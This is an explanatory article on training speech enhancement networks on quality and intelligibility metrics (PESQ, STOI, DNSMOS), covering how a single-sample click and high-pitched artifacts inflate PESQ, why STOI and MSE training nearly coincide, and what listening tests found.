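The effect of training on PESQ also depends on the other losses. In the MetricGAN test, PESQ replaced mask error, a crude objective. In 2026, it was added to losses that already worked well, which are harder to improve on. PESQ might be a better objective than mask error and still add nothing to a good set of losses.

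A different set might also have kept SB-SGMSE+ from going wrong. Its developers did not include SI-SDR, which the makers of torch-pesq recommend as a companion to their loss. *Investigating training objective for flow matching-based speech enhancement* (2025) adds both:

$$L = L_{\text{flow}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{PESQ}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{SI-SDR}}$$

$L_{\text{flow}}$ is the main loss of a flow-matching model, another relative of diffusion models, and $\alpha_p$ and $\alpha_s$ set the balance. The paper warns that optimizing PESQ directly can distort the speech unnaturally. In 2024, de Oliveira and colleagues trained a model on PESQ alone, and it came last in their listening test. The 2026 study did not include a model with both losses, and such a model might do better than SB-SGMSE+ did. However, SEMamba had several other losses and kept its SI-SDR near 20 dB on matched data, and listeners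 still did not prefer the version with PESQ.

Finally, the listeners differed. Audio experts in a soundproof booth may notice artifacts that other people miss, and may mind them more than a little leftover noise. Someone on a phone call might choose differently. No study has compared both groups on the same pairs.

A test with ordinary listeners suggests that PESQ is a poor guide for them as well, at least when they compare current models. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) recruited 92 volunteers online to compare four models: MP-SENet, MambAttention, MeanFlowSE and StoRM. All four were trained on VoiceBank-DEMAND, but the 45 test clips came from the 2020 challenge data, so they did not match the training data. For each pair, the volunteers chose the version they would prefer for everyday listening or said they had no preference.

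The difference in PESQ between two outputs had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the listeners' preference. SI-SDR, which contains no model of hearing, reached 0.47. Volunteers preferred MambAttention to each of the other three models and showed no clear preference among those three, even though MP-SENet was trained with a PESQ discriminator. The models also differ in architecture, so this test can't isolate the effect of a PESQ loss.

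Jepsen and Jensen also tested whether people could hear a difference. They played three clips, two of them identical, and asked which was the odd one out. Volunteers were right 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Their success rate on a given pair barely correlated with the pair's difference in PESQ (0.05), so two outputs can have nearly the same PESQ and still sound different.

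## How can speech get a high PESQ score and still sound bad?

In the 2026 listening test, every model trained on PESQ was also trained on other losses, which limited how far its output could move from the clean speech. In 2024, de Oliveira and colleagues trained a network called the PESQetarian on PESQ alone. It reached a PESQ of 3.82 on VoiceBank-DEMAND, which would have counted as state of the art, but listeners rated its output below the unprocessed recordings.

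### One network, three objectives

De Oliveira and colleagues trained the same network three times. It is an NCSN++, a type of U-Net, with about 30 million parameters. Its convolutional layers shrink the spectrogram in stages, so that the deeper layers can relate distant parts of a recording, and then expand it to full size again. Diffusion models run this kind of network many times per recording, but here it runs only once.

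The network takes the complex spectrogram of the noisy recording and outputs a complex spectrogram of the enhanced speech. Like SB-SGMSE+, it can therefore add sounds that were not in the recording.

The three versions differ only in their loss. The baseline minimizes the squared error of the waveform (MSE). The PESQetarian minimizes only the loss from torch-pesq, the differentiable version of PESQ. The remaining version, PESQ-SDR, minimizes

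$$L = 0.9\,L_{\text{PESQ}} + 0.1 \times 0.5\,L_{\text{SDR}}$$

$L_{\text{PESQ}}$ falls as PESQ rises, while $L_{\text{SDR}}$ rises with SI-SDR. Minimizing their sum therefore raises PESQ and lowers SI-SDR, which rewards the network for distorting the speech. De Oliveira and colleagues used this loss to search for severe distortions that still get a good PESQ score.

De Oliveira and colleagues trained for up to 200 epochs on VoiceBank-DEMAND, with two speakers held out for validation. From each run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest PESQ on those two speakers. They selected the baseline's checkpoint the same way, which slightly raised its PESQ too.

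### What the other measurements showed

These are the average scores on the test set. The word error rate is the percentage of words that the speech recognizer QuartzNet transcribes differently from the clean recording.

| Version | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR | ESTOI | DNSMOS OVRL | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 dB | 0.79 | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| MSE | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 dB | 0.87 | 3.13 | 7.6% |
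| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 dB | 0.84 | 2.06 | 8.5% |
| PESQ-SDR | 3.26 | 1.44 | −70.6 dB | 0.72 | 1.70 | 60.4% |

The PESQetarian scores a full point higher than the MSE version on PESQ and worse on everything else. Its POLQA score is near the bottom of the five-point scale, though the POLQA averages cover only 41 to 57% of the clips. Its SI-SDR of −19.8 dB means the error in the waveform has about 95 times the energy of the speech. SI-SDR ignores overall loudness, so a wrong volume setting can't explain this.

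ESTOI and the word error rate changed much less. The PESQetarian's ESTOI was between those of the unprocessed speech and the MSE version, and the recognizer made about as many mistakes on its output as on the unprocessed speech. The words were evidently still intelligible, so someone who checked only for that would have found little wrong with the model.

The PESQetarian adds high-pitched artifacts that are obvious as soon as one plays the files. ESTOI uses the same frequency bands as STOI, and the highest band ends at about 4.3 kHz. If the artifacts lie above that, they can't affect the ESTOI score.

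In the listening test, ten audio experts each heard ten randomly chosen clips longer than four seconds. They rated five unlabeled versions of each clip, played in random order, from 0 to 100: the output of each of the three models, the noisy recording and the clean original. The MSE version got the best ratings of the three models. Both models trained on PESQ were rated below the noisy recording, and the PESQetarian came last.

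A PESQ leaderboard doesn't show which high-scoring models sound bad. HyperAI's *Speech Enhancement On Demand*, which ranks models by their PESQ on VoiceBank-DEMAND, lists the PESQetarian first, ahead of a model that scored 3.73.

De Oliveira and colleagues did not trace the high-pitched artifacts to a particular step of PESQ. One candidate is equalization, PESQ's adjustment of the clean spectrum towards the degraded one. In the version by Kim and colleagues, on which torch-pesq builds, this step multiplies the clean power in each frequency band by

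$$\frac{P_{\text{out}}+1000}{P_{\text{clean}}+1000}$$

where $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ are the average powers of the output and the clean speech in that band. Suppose the clean speech averages 1,000 in some high band, and a steady whistle brings the output to 10,000. The factor is 11,000/2,000 = 5.5, so PESQ compares the output with an average clean power of 5,500. A tenfold excess has shrunk to less than twofold.

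Equalization can be at most part of the explanation, though. During a pause, the clean speech has no power to scale up, so the whistle should still count as distortion there.

### A loud click at the start

The PESQ-SDR model begins every utterance with a click so much louder than the speech that the rest of the recording becomes inaudible. This probably explains why the recognizer got most of the words wrong. The web page where de Oliveira and colleagues published the audio warns visitors to turn down the volume and protect their hearing.

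The model also outputs only negative samples. This constant offset is inaudible, and wideband PESQ excludes frequencies below 50 Hz, but SI-SDR counts the offset as error. The offset is probably a way to lower SI-SDR without lowering PESQ.

To make this model's speech audible in the listening test, de Oliveira and colleagues cut the first half second from all the clips and removed the two lowest frequency bands. Even without the click, listeners rated the result below the noisy recording. Part of the damage was quantization noise, the roughness heard when a file has too few steps to represent a quiet sound. A 16-bit file has 32,767 steps between silence and its loudest value. If the file is scaled so that a click with an amplitude of 666 sits at the loudest value, speech with a typical amplitude of 0.05 spans only two or three steps.

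The click might have come only from the reward for distortion. To test whether a click also raises PESQ, de Oliveira and colleagues changed only the first sample of each noisy test recording and left the noise in place. They searched for the value that raised PESQ most. The median across the test clips was 666, whereas audio samples normally lie between −1 and 1.

Setting the first sample of every clip to 666 raised the average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on the public leaderboard in June 2024. That score is slightly above CMGAN's 3.41 and well above the 2.78 that the 30-million-parameter network reached when trained to remove the noise.

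### How one sample changes the score

The click works by corrupting PESQ's level alignment. PESQ measures a recording's level by summing its squared samples, and a single huge sample can dominate that sum.

Our three-second cafeteria clip has 48,000 samples at 16,000 per second. Suppose their root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, the square root of the average squared sample, is 0.05. The energy of the clip is then

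$$48{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 120$$

A click of 666 adds $666^2 = 443{,}556$, which brings the total to about 443,676. Amplitude is proportional to the square root of energy, so the estimated level is too high by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{443{,}676}{120}} \approx 61$$

Because of the click, the algorithm overestimates the clip's amplitude by a factor of 61 and turns the clip down about 36 dB too much. The clean recording has no click, so it stays at the correct level.

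This calculation is simplified because, according to AudioLabs, torch-pesq measures the level only between 325 Hz and 3.25 kHz. A click spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so only about 37% of it falls in that band, whereas most of the energy in speech does. If all the energy of our clip lay in the band, the level would still be about 37 times too high, instead of 61.

A clip's PESQ score goes up when the clip is much too quiet, even though it should then match the clean speech badly. De Oliveira and colleagues report that the wrong level makes PESQ severely underestimate the disturbance, and the formulas that Kim and colleagues give suggest how this happens.

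Consider a pause between words, where the clean power in some band is 0 and the cafeteria noise has a power of 4,000. PESQ weights added sound by the factor $h$, which here is

$$h=\left(\frac{4{,}000+50}{0+50}\right)^{1.2} \approx 195$$

PESQ caps this at 12, so the noise gets the heaviest possible penalty. With the click in place, the amplitude of the noise drops by a factor of 61 and its power by a factor of about 3,700, to roughly 1.1. This makes $h$ about 1.03. PESQ treats any $h$ below 3 as 0, so the asymmetric penalty for the noise disappears. The symmetric disturbance also shrinks, because hardly any audible noise is left.

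The speech is now too quiet by the same 36 dB. PESQ should count this as missing sound, but missing sound adds nothing to the asymmetric penalty. Equalization also lowers the clean speech towards the level of the output, by up to 20 dB in each band, which removes more than half of the difference. Because both recordings are then quieter, the loudness differences between them are also smaller.

If a model only turned down its whole output, level alignment would turn it up again and remove the benefit, but the click prevents that correction.

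The click itself ought to be a massive disturbance, but PESQ never compares it with anything. Before computing each frame of the spectrogram, the algorithm multiplies the samples by a Hann window, a smooth curve that fades in from zero and out again. AudioLabs gives the window a length of 512 samples, so sample $n$ of a frame has the weight

$$w[n] = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi n}{512}\right)$$

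The window's weight is exactly 0 at $n=0$. Each frame starts 256 samples after the previous one, so the recording's first sample belongs only to the first frame, where the window sets it to zero. Level alignment happens before windowing, so it still uses the click at full strength. A click in the middle of the frame, at $n=256$, would have a weight of 1 and enter the spectrogram at its full height.

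The ITU had advised against using PESQ on recordings like these. De Oliveira and colleagues note that the ITU's *Application guide for objective quality measurement*, a supplement it expects PESQ users to follow, recommends at least half a second of silence before and after the speech. If an evaluator adds that silence after enhancement, the click is no longer the first sample, so the window no longer hides it, but the level estimate would still be wrong.

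The scores on individual clips fit this account. The six test clips on the web page have PESQ scores from 1.10 to 3.04 before processing, and five of them score between 3.28 and 3.75 after the PESQ-SDR model processes them. That model raised the noisiest clip from 1.10 to 3.28, while the MSE version, which actually removes noise, raised it to 2.39. Once the level is wrong, the score depends much less on how noisy the recording was.

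### Optimizing the waveform directly

PESQ can be exploited without a neural network. De Oliveira and colleagues also took six noisy test clips and adjusted the audio samples directly, following the gradient of torch-pesq for 25,000 steps. To rule out the click, they kept the first and last few hundred samples fixed.

| Score | Noisy clips | After optimization |
|---|---|---|
| torch-pesq | 1.89 | 4.40 |
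| PESQ | 1.91 | 3.76 |
| POLQA | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| SI-SDR | 8.5 dB | 0.5 dB |
| ESTOI | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| DNSMOS OVRL | 2.63 | 2.08 |

PESQ improved on all six clips, but every measure other than the two versions of PESQ got worse on average. In an informal check, de Oliveira and colleagues heard distortions and strong noise, some of it louder than in the original recordings.

At every step of this procedure, torch-pesq compared the waveform with the clean recording, an advantage that no enhancement model has. The clean recording scores 4.64, the highest possible PESQ, but many other waveforms score nearly as high. The gradient led from the noisy clips to some of those waveforms, and the procedure could not correct errors that PESQ does not measure.

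Both kinds of error show up in the table. Before optimization, torch-pesq and the official PESQ differed by 0.02 points on average. Afterwards they differed by 0.64, compared with the typical difference of 0.14 that Torcoli and colleagues found on ordinary processed audio. The torch-pesq score rose by 2.51 points and the official PESQ score by 1.85, while the POLQA score fell. On some clips, the official PESQ score began to drop late in the procedure while the torch-pesq loss was still improving. Quality-Net, a learned predictor, had failed in the same way. Evidently a handwritten copy of PESQ can fail this way too, even when it differs from the original only in small details.

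The PESQetarian does about as well as direct optimization, even though it has no access to the clean speech when it processes a clip. It averages 3.68 on the same six clips and scores higher than direct optimization on three of them. On one clip it reaches 4.55, within 0.1 of a perfect score.

### Repairing the level estimate

De Oliveira and colleagues found a simple fix for the click. Their version of torch-pesq multiplies the 85th percentile of the squared samples by the number of samples, instead of adding up all the squared samples.

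In a clip of 48,000 samples, 7,200 lie above the 85th percentile. Making one of them enormous doesn't change the percentile, because only the order of the samples matters. To raise the estimate substantially, a model would have to make thousands of samples louder, which would be visible in the spectrogram. The new estimate doesn't have to equal the true energy, because the algorithm applies the same rule to both recordings and similar biases largely cancel out.

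With this change, the click has almost no effect on torch-pesq's scores, which still correlate at 0.973 with the official PESQ on the test set. The change therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, at least on recordings like those in the test set.

The repair does not address the high-pitched artifacts. The PESQetarian does not rely on a click, so a more robust level estimate does not stop it from inflating its score. The direct optimization also raised PESQ without a click. In addition, the repair applies only to torch-pesq. De Oliveira and colleagues worked out the flaw from that package's code, but a click raises the official score too, so evaluating a model with the official program can still give a misleading result.

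### How far this applies to ordinary models

In their 2026 study, de Oliveira and colleagues built these models to expose flaws in PESQ. They call training on PESQ alone an extreme case, since most developers use it as one loss among several. A waveform loss would penalize both the click and an error with 95 times the energy of the speech, though how well it does so depends on how the losses are weighted. Optimizing PESQ directly raised it at the expense of SI-SDR on every clip, so de Oliveira and colleagues advise tuning the balance carefully when a model trains on both.

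Which weakness in the metric a network exploits, and how far, also depends on the loss weights and the random values training starts from. Another run of the same experiment might produce different or milder artifacts. The PESQ-SDR model is the least typical, because its objective rewarded distorting the speech.

The PESQetarian was trained without that incentive, though, and listeners liked it even less. The click doesn't depend on a lucky training run either, since anyone can add it by setting the first sample of a noisy recording to 666.

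## Does training on STOI make speech easier to understand?

STOI is much easier to train on than PESQ because it doesn't search for delays and its penalties don't jump suddenly. Researchers can therefore use nearly the whole computation as a network's loss, and several groups did so in 2018. Their networks scored well on STOI, but networks trained on mean squared error (MSE) often scored just as well. Listeners have also not reliably understood more words when STOI was higher.

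### Training on whole utterances

STOI compares stretches of 30 frames, so it can't serve as the loss for a network that processes each frame separately. *End-to-End Waveform Utterance Enhancement for Direct Evaluation Metrics Optimization* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used a network built entirely from filters that slide along the waveform. The network accepts an utterance of any length and outputs the whole enhanced waveform, from which the loss function computes STOI.

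They trained this network on waveform MSE, on STOI, and on both together:

$$J = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\left(\frac{\alpha}{L_u}\lVert x_u-\hat{x}_u\rVert_2^2 - \text{STOI}(x_u,\hat{x}_u)\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of utterances, $L_u$ is the number of samples in utterance $u$, and $x_u$ and $\hat{x}_u$ are its clean and enhanced waveforms. They set $\alpha$ to 100 to bring the two terms to a similar scale.

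The loss includes an MSE term because STOI leaves much of the output unconstrained. STOI discards frames in which the clean speech is silent and ignores frequencies above about 4.3 kHz. It also ignores a constant added to an envelope. If the clean envelope is (1, 3, 5, 3) and the output is (3, 5, 7, 5), the output has a steady hiss added to the syllable, but the correlation between them is still exactly 1.

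The network trained on STOI alone behaved accordingly. It left noise in the pauses and removed most of the sound at high frequencies. These are the scores for one sentence in engine noise at −3 dB:

| Training loss | STOI | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| None (unprocessed) | 0.647 | 1.56 |
| MSE | 0.776 | 1.85 |
| STOI | 0.796 | 1.72 |
| MSE and STOI | 0.786 | 1.88 |

Twenty native speakers of Mandarin then listened to sentences in engine or street noise at −3 or −6 dB. For every combination of noise and processing, they heard ten sentences of ten characters and repeated what they had understood. They understood more of the STOI-trained network's speech than of the MSE-trained network's, although they rated its quality lower. The combined loss gave the best results for both intelligibility and quality. The improvement was very small at −3 dB, where listeners already got about 80% of the characters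 right without any processing, but statistically significant at −6 dB.

This is the best evidence that a STOI loss can help listeners, but the conditions were favorable because all the sentences came from one speaker, whose voice the network had also trained on. Kolbæk and colleagues note that neural networks can improve intelligibility to some extent when they have such prior knowledge of the speaker or the noise. Google's speech recognizer also made more mistakes on the STOI-trained network's output than on the MSE-trained network's. Fu and colleagues suspect that leftover noise caused this.

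### Approximate STOI against mean squared error

Kolbæk and colleagues compared the two objectives more closely. Their system has a small network for each of STOI's 15 bands, which estimates a gain between 0 and 1 for every frame in that band. One version maximizes approximate STOI, which is the envelope correlation without STOI's clipping step. The other minimizes the squared error between the same clean and enhanced envelopes. Both versions have the same architecture and training data, but each uses the learning rate that worked best for it.

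The table gives real STOI scores, averaged over −5, 0 and 5 dB. Both versions were trained on the first four noises but not the last two.

| Noise | Unprocessed | Trained on approximate STOI | Trained on MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-shaped noise | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Six-voice babble | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Cafeteria | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Street | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Bus | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
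| Pedestrian area | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Training on approximate STOI raised STOI by 0.05 to 0.12, and training on MSE raised it at least as much. The version trained on approximate STOI maximized envelope correlation directly, yet it scored at most 0.03 higher on that measure than the MSE version. The two versions also processed the speech in much the same way. The gains they applied correlated at more than 0.9 in the three noises for which Kolbæk and colleagues report the correlation.

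A more conventional network, trained on the MSE of the ordinary spectrogram, also did about as well as one trained on approximate STOI. In babble, it scored 0.66 at −5 dB and 0.92 at 5 dB, while a system trained on approximate STOI for that noise scored 0.66 and 0.90. The conventional network had much larger layers, but a version with layers the same size as the STOI system's scored 0.64 and 0.91.

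### Why the two objectives nearly coincide

*On the Relationship Between Short-Time Objective Intelligibility and ... Mean-Square Error* (Kolbæk, Tan and Jensen, 2018) gives a mathematical explanation. Noise hides part of the speech, so many clean envelopes $\mathbf{x}$ could be consistent with one noisy envelope $\mathbf{y}$. An enhancement network has to output a single estimate, and the best estimate depends on how the loss weights these possibilities.

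For squared error, the best answer is their average:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{MSE}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{y}]$$

For correlation, let $\mathbf{d}$ be the clean envelope minus its own mean, and let $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ be the network's answer, also with its mean removed and scaled to length 1. The expected correlation is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}\,\middle|\,\mathbf{y}\right]^T\hat{\mathbf{e}}$$

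This product is largest when $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ points in the same direction as the vector on its left. The estimate that maximizes correlation is therefore also an average of the possible clean envelopes, but with each envelope scaled to the same length before averaging.

The order of scaling and averaging stops mattering if all the possible envelopes have nearly the same length $\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert$. As the number of frames grows,

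$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}\,\middle|\,\mathbf{y}\right] \rightarrow \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}\,\middle|\,\mathbf{y}\right]\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{d}\mid\mathbf{y}]$$

The first factor on the right is a number, and the second is $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{MSE}}$ minus its mean. Correlation doesn't depend on scale or offset, so the MSE estimate already has the highest expected correlation.

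A four-frame example illustrates the condition on length. Suppose the clean envelope is equally likely to be (1, 3, 5, 3) or (3, 5, 3, 1). Both vary by the same amount around their means. The estimate that minimizes MSE is their average, (2, 4, 4, 2), which has a correlation of 0.71 with each, and no other estimate has a higher expected correlation.

If the second possibility is three times as loud, (9, 15, 9, 3), the average becomes (5, 9, 7, 3), which mostly follows the louder envelope. It correlates at 0.95 with that envelope and 0.32 with the other, or 0.63 on average. The earlier answer of (2, 4, 4, 2) still correlates at 0.71 with both, so a network trained on correlation would score higher here.

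Long segments rule out most such cases if the uncertainty in each frame is independent of the others, because frames that are louder than expected offset those that are quieter, and the total hardly changes. Similarly, a single die can show anything from 1 to 6, but the sum of 30 dice is nearly always within 20% of its average of 105.

The result therefore depends on several conditions:

- Given the noisy envelope, the clean values in different frames are independent.
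- The segment is long, strictly speaking infinitely long.
- STOI's clipping step has little effect.
- The squared error is computed on the amplitudes in STOI's frequency bands.
- Both networks come close to the best possible answer for their loss.

Speech enhancement methods commonly assume that frames are independent, but this is only roughly true of real speech, since neighboring frames overlap and often belong to the same syllable. Kolbæk and colleagues therefore tested the prediction by training pairs of systems on segments of 4 to 80 frames, or about 50 milliseconds to one second. The gap in envelope correlation between the paired systems shrank as the segments grew and nearly vanished at 80 frames. Their actual STOI scores were within 0.01 of each other from 15 frames upward, so the 30 frames STOI uses are long enough in practice.

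Where these conditions hold, training on STOI instead of MSE can barely raise the STOI score. A better network or better training data can still raise it with either loss.

The result of Fu and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because their baseline minimized the squared error of the waveform. That error depends on phase, which STOI ignores. A waveform with its sign flipped sounds identical and has the same STOI, but its squared error is large. Kolbæk and colleagues suggest learning rates as another possible reason for the difference in results. The best rate for their correlation loss was 200 times the best rate for MSE, and of the four studies they compared, only theirs explicitly reported using different rates for different losses.

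### Listening tests in which STOI was wrong

The derivation only concerns STOI scores. Whether listeners understand more is a separate question, and several studies found that they did not.

Gelderblom, Tronstad and Viggen (2017), in *Subjective Intelligibility of Deep Neural Network-Based Speech Enhancement*, asked 15 people to pick out words in noise before and after enhancement. They measured the speech recognition threshold, the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener understands half the words. STOI predicted that enhancement would improve intelligibility or leave it unchanged, but the threshold rose by 4 dB, meaning that listeners needed the speech to be that much louder relative to the noise.

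In *Subjective evaluation of a noise-reduced training target* (2018), Gelderblom, Tronstad and Viggen compared that network, which was trained to output clean speech, with a new one trained to output speech with the noise lowered by 10 dB. Both networks minimized the squared error of log spectra. STOI was not part of the loss, but they used it to choose the final version of each network from many candidates.

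Twelve of the original listeners took the new test. They heard five-word Norwegian sentences and chose each word from ten options on a screen. The table shows how much the threshold changed with enhancement. The value for the first network in traffic noise comes from the 15 listeners of 2017.

| Training target | Traffic noise | Cafeteria babble |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 3.9 dB worse | 2.4 dB worse |
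| Noise lowered by 10 dB | 1.4 dB worse | 0.6 dB worse |

All four changes were statistically significant, and STOI had predicted a slight improvement for both networks at the relevant noise levels. In earlier research, the share of words understood changed by an average of 7.5 percentage points per decibel. At that rate, the 3.9 dB change would lower the share of words understood by roughly 30 points, although the rate varied from 1 to 44 points per decibel between tests.

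A separate quality test with 23 people suggests that distortion made the speech harder to understand. At 0 and 10 dB, listeners found the noise less intrusive after enhancement but the speech more distorted. The gentler network distorted the speech less and also reduced intelligibility less.

Newer networks and other metrics have had similar problems. *On the Predictive Power of Objective Intelligibility Metrics* (2023) reports a test in which 50 listeners heard speech enhanced by a more recent type of network, which processes complex spectrograms. None of the five popular intelligibility metrics tested reliably predicted the listeners' results, and all five overestimated how intelligible the enhanced speech was.

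López-Espejo and Jensen (2026), in *An Objective Intelligibility Metric Evaluation on Spanish Speech*, tested FullSubNet+, which estimates a mask, and SGMSE+, a diffusion model. Both are widely used, and neither was trained on STOI. Twenty-six native Spanish speakers each heard 198 five-word sentences, unprocessed or enhanced. The sentences were presented without noise and in bus station noise at ten signal-to-noise ratios from −15 to 10 dB. FullSubNet+ slightly increased the percentage of words the listeners recognized. SGMSE+ lowered it substantially in heavy noise, although ESTOI generally predicted an improvement except at extremely low signal-to-noise ratios.

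SGMSE+ was trained only on English speech at signal-to-noise ratios of 0 dB and above, so its training data included neither Spanish nor heavy noise. When the noise is very heavy, diffusion models can also generate speech sounds that weren't in the original, and these may sound natural but be wrong.

STOI did well by the usual standard in this study: its rank correlation with word recognition was 0.95 across all noise levels and kinds of processing. But most of that correlation arises because both fall as noise increases, and someone choosing a model needs to compare models at the same noise level. From −12.5 to −2.5 dB, STOI scores put unprocessed speech and the two models in the same order as listeners' word recognition did, but at 10 dB the order was exactly reversed. The reversal may be chance, since there were only three items to rank and listeners had little difficulty understanding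 speech at 10 dB. However, López-Espejo and Jensen point out that an earlier study of several neural enhancement systems also found negative relationships between STOI and word recognition in some noises.

None of these tests included a network trained on STOI, so they are only indirect evidence of what a STOI loss does to intelligibility. They show that STOI can mispredict the intelligibility of speech produced by enhancement networks. A STOI loss can't correct that error, because it rewards whatever STOI overestimates. If MSE training already brings a network close to the highest STOI it can reach, a version trained on STOI may well have the same problem.

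### Changing the speech before it is played

Intelligibility metrics have worked better as training targets for systems that modify clean speech before it is played in a noisy place than for speech enhancement. Given information about the noise on a station platform, such a system can change an announcement before the loudspeaker plays it, for instance by moving energy from frequencies that the noise will drown out to frequencies that listeners will hear.

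*iMetricGAN* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2020) adapted MetricGAN to this task. Its generator receives the clean speech and the noise, and outputs a gain for each cell of the speech spectrogram. The gains can range from about 0.08 to almost 250, but a final step restores the original total energy, so the network can't score higher just by turning up the volume. The discriminator learns to predict ESTOI and SIIB (speech intelligibility in bits), so neither network trains on STOI itself. SIIB estimates how much information the clean speech and the noisy result share.

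MSE would be useless as a training loss here because the input is already clean, so leaving it unchanged would minimize the error. No recording exists of perfectly intelligible speech for a given noise, so the model is trained to maximize the metrics instead.

For English sentences in cafeteria noise, iMetricGAN raised ESTOI from 0.305 to 0.476 and SIIB (rescaled to 0–1) from 0.390 to 0.689. SSDRC, a strong conventional method that reshapes the spectrum and evens out the loudness, reached an ESTOI of 0.473 and a SIIB of 0.647.

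The organizers of the Hurricane Challenge 2, a contest for this task, then ran the listening test. They mixed the speech with new cafeteria noise at three levels and simulated three amounts of reverberation. More than 60 people each for English, German and Spanish typed what they heard. Listeners got significantly more words right with iMetricGAN than with unmodified speech in every condition, even though the network had trained without English or reverberation.

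This is stronger evidence than the tests of STOI-trained enhancement, because it had far more listeners and unfamiliar conditions. It shows that a network can both raise ESTOI and SIIB and help listeners. However, the comparison with unmodified speech does not show how much of the gain came from training on the metrics, since other methods can also make announcements easier to understand.

The difference between the tasks is a likely explanation. An enhancement network has to estimate which parts of a recording are speech, and it can delete a consonant or add one that wasn't there. iMetricGAN starts with every consonant intact and mainly has to keep the noise from covering them. Gelderblom and colleagues note that researchers designed these metrics for the simple case of added noise. iMetricGAN's task is also closer to that case.

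*Multi-Metric Optimization using Generative Adversarial Networks for Near-End Speech Intelligibility Enhancement* (2021) added speech quality metrics to iMetricGAN's training targets. In listening tests, this improved both speech quality and the number of keywords people understood, probably because the network produced fewer audible artifacts.

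## What happened when enhancement models were trained on DNSMOS?

PESQ and STOI compare the output with a clean original, so training a network to maximize them requires artificial mixtures. Real recordings differ from these mixtures in their microphones, rooms and noises, and people talk differently at a party than when they read sentences aloud. Leglaive and colleagues argue that no artificial training set can match every situation, and that enhancement can suffer when the match is poor. DNSMOS needs only the processed recording, so someone who wants to improve speech at dinner parties could train a network on recordings of dinner parties.

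PESQNet, the predictor described earlier, made this possible for PESQ too. *Employing Real Training Data for Deep Noise Suppression* (Xu, Sach and colleagues, 2023) used a similar predictor to train an enhancement model on real recordings, and the model beat its baseline by 0.05 DNSMOS points on both artificial and real test data. But these predictors can learn only from artificial mixtures, whereas a discriminator that imitates DNSMOS can keep learning from true DNSMOS scores on real recordings.

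### MetricGAN-U

DNSMOS is a neural network, but Microsoft had not released its weights when Fu and colleagues wanted to train on it in 2021. They could only submit audio to an online service and get scores back. They therefore treated DNSMOS as a black box, as they had treated PESQ, and removed the clean speech from MetricGAN's losses. In MetricGAN-U (the U stands for "unsupervised"), these become

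$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\left[(D(\hat{x})-Q'(\hat{x}))^2 + (D(y)-Q'(y))^2\right]$$

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\left[(D(\hat{x})-s)^2\right]$$

$y$ is the noisy recording, $\hat{x}$ is the generator's output, $Q'$ is DNSMOS rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s$ is the target score. Neither loss measures whether the output still contains what the speaker said. The output is tied to the recording only because the generator produces a mask, which can turn parts of the recording down but cannot add anything.

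Fu and colleagues trained on the noisy half of VoiceBank-DEMAND and compared the network at two points in training. One was the point at which PESQ peaked on the validation clips, and the other was the end, after 600 epochs. (Finding the PESQ peak requires clean speech, so a project with only real recordings couldn't stop there.)

| | PESQ | DNSMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed speech | 1.97 | 3.048 |
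| Wiener filter | 2.22 | 3.050 |
| MetricGAN-U at the PESQ peak | 2.45 | 2.891 |
| MetricGAN-U after 600 epochs | 2.13 | 3.151 |
| Recurrent network trained on MSE, with clean speech | 2.71 | 3.367 |

When PESQ peaked during training, DNSMOS was lower than for the unprocessed speech, even though DNSMOS was the training target. Further training raised DNSMOS by 0.26 but reversed two thirds of the PESQ gain, so the two metrics rank these versions in opposite order. Fu and colleagues trusted DNSMOS because it had correlated better with listeners' ratings in earlier tests, and they played only the final version to people.

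Fifteen listeners rated 40 clips in three versions each. The unprocessed speech got a MOS of 3.083, the Wiener filter (a classical method that needs no training data) got 3.387, and MetricGAN-U got 3.556, which was statistically significantly higher than both. Training on DNSMOS alone can therefore improve speech, at least on matched data and with a mask that cannot add sound. DNSMOS understated the improvement, rising by only 0.10 while the listeners' average rose by 0.47.

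The test did not include the earlier version, so it doesn't show whether listeners would have liked that version even more. It also left out the network trained on MSE, which had higher PESQ and DNSMOS scores than either version of MetricGAN-U. Fu and colleagues expect more training data to narrow that gap, since noisy speech is easy to collect.

In *Unsupervised Speech Enhancement Using Data-Defined Priors*, Klement, Maciejewski and colleagues (2025) point out that a model like MetricGAN-U is limited by the quality of the predictor that guides it, however many recordings it trains on, and that retraining a predictor like DNSMOS is expensive. MetricGAN-U has the highest DNSMOS in their comparison of unsupervised methods, at 3.15, but they caution that it had trained on that score. Another problem is that the comparison gives the unprocessed test speech a DNSMOS of 2.54, while Fu and colleagues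 measured 3.05 on the same test set, so the scores probably come from different versions of DNSMOS.

### Removing reverberation with SRMR

Fu and colleagues also used MetricGAN-U to remove reverberation, the echoes that smear speech in a room. For this task they replaced DNSMOS as the target with the speech-to-reverberation modulation energy ratio (SRMR), a formula that also needs no clean original. The loudness of speech fluctuates slowly, while reverberation adds faster fluctuations, so SRMR divides the energy of the slow fluctuations by the energy of the fast ones.

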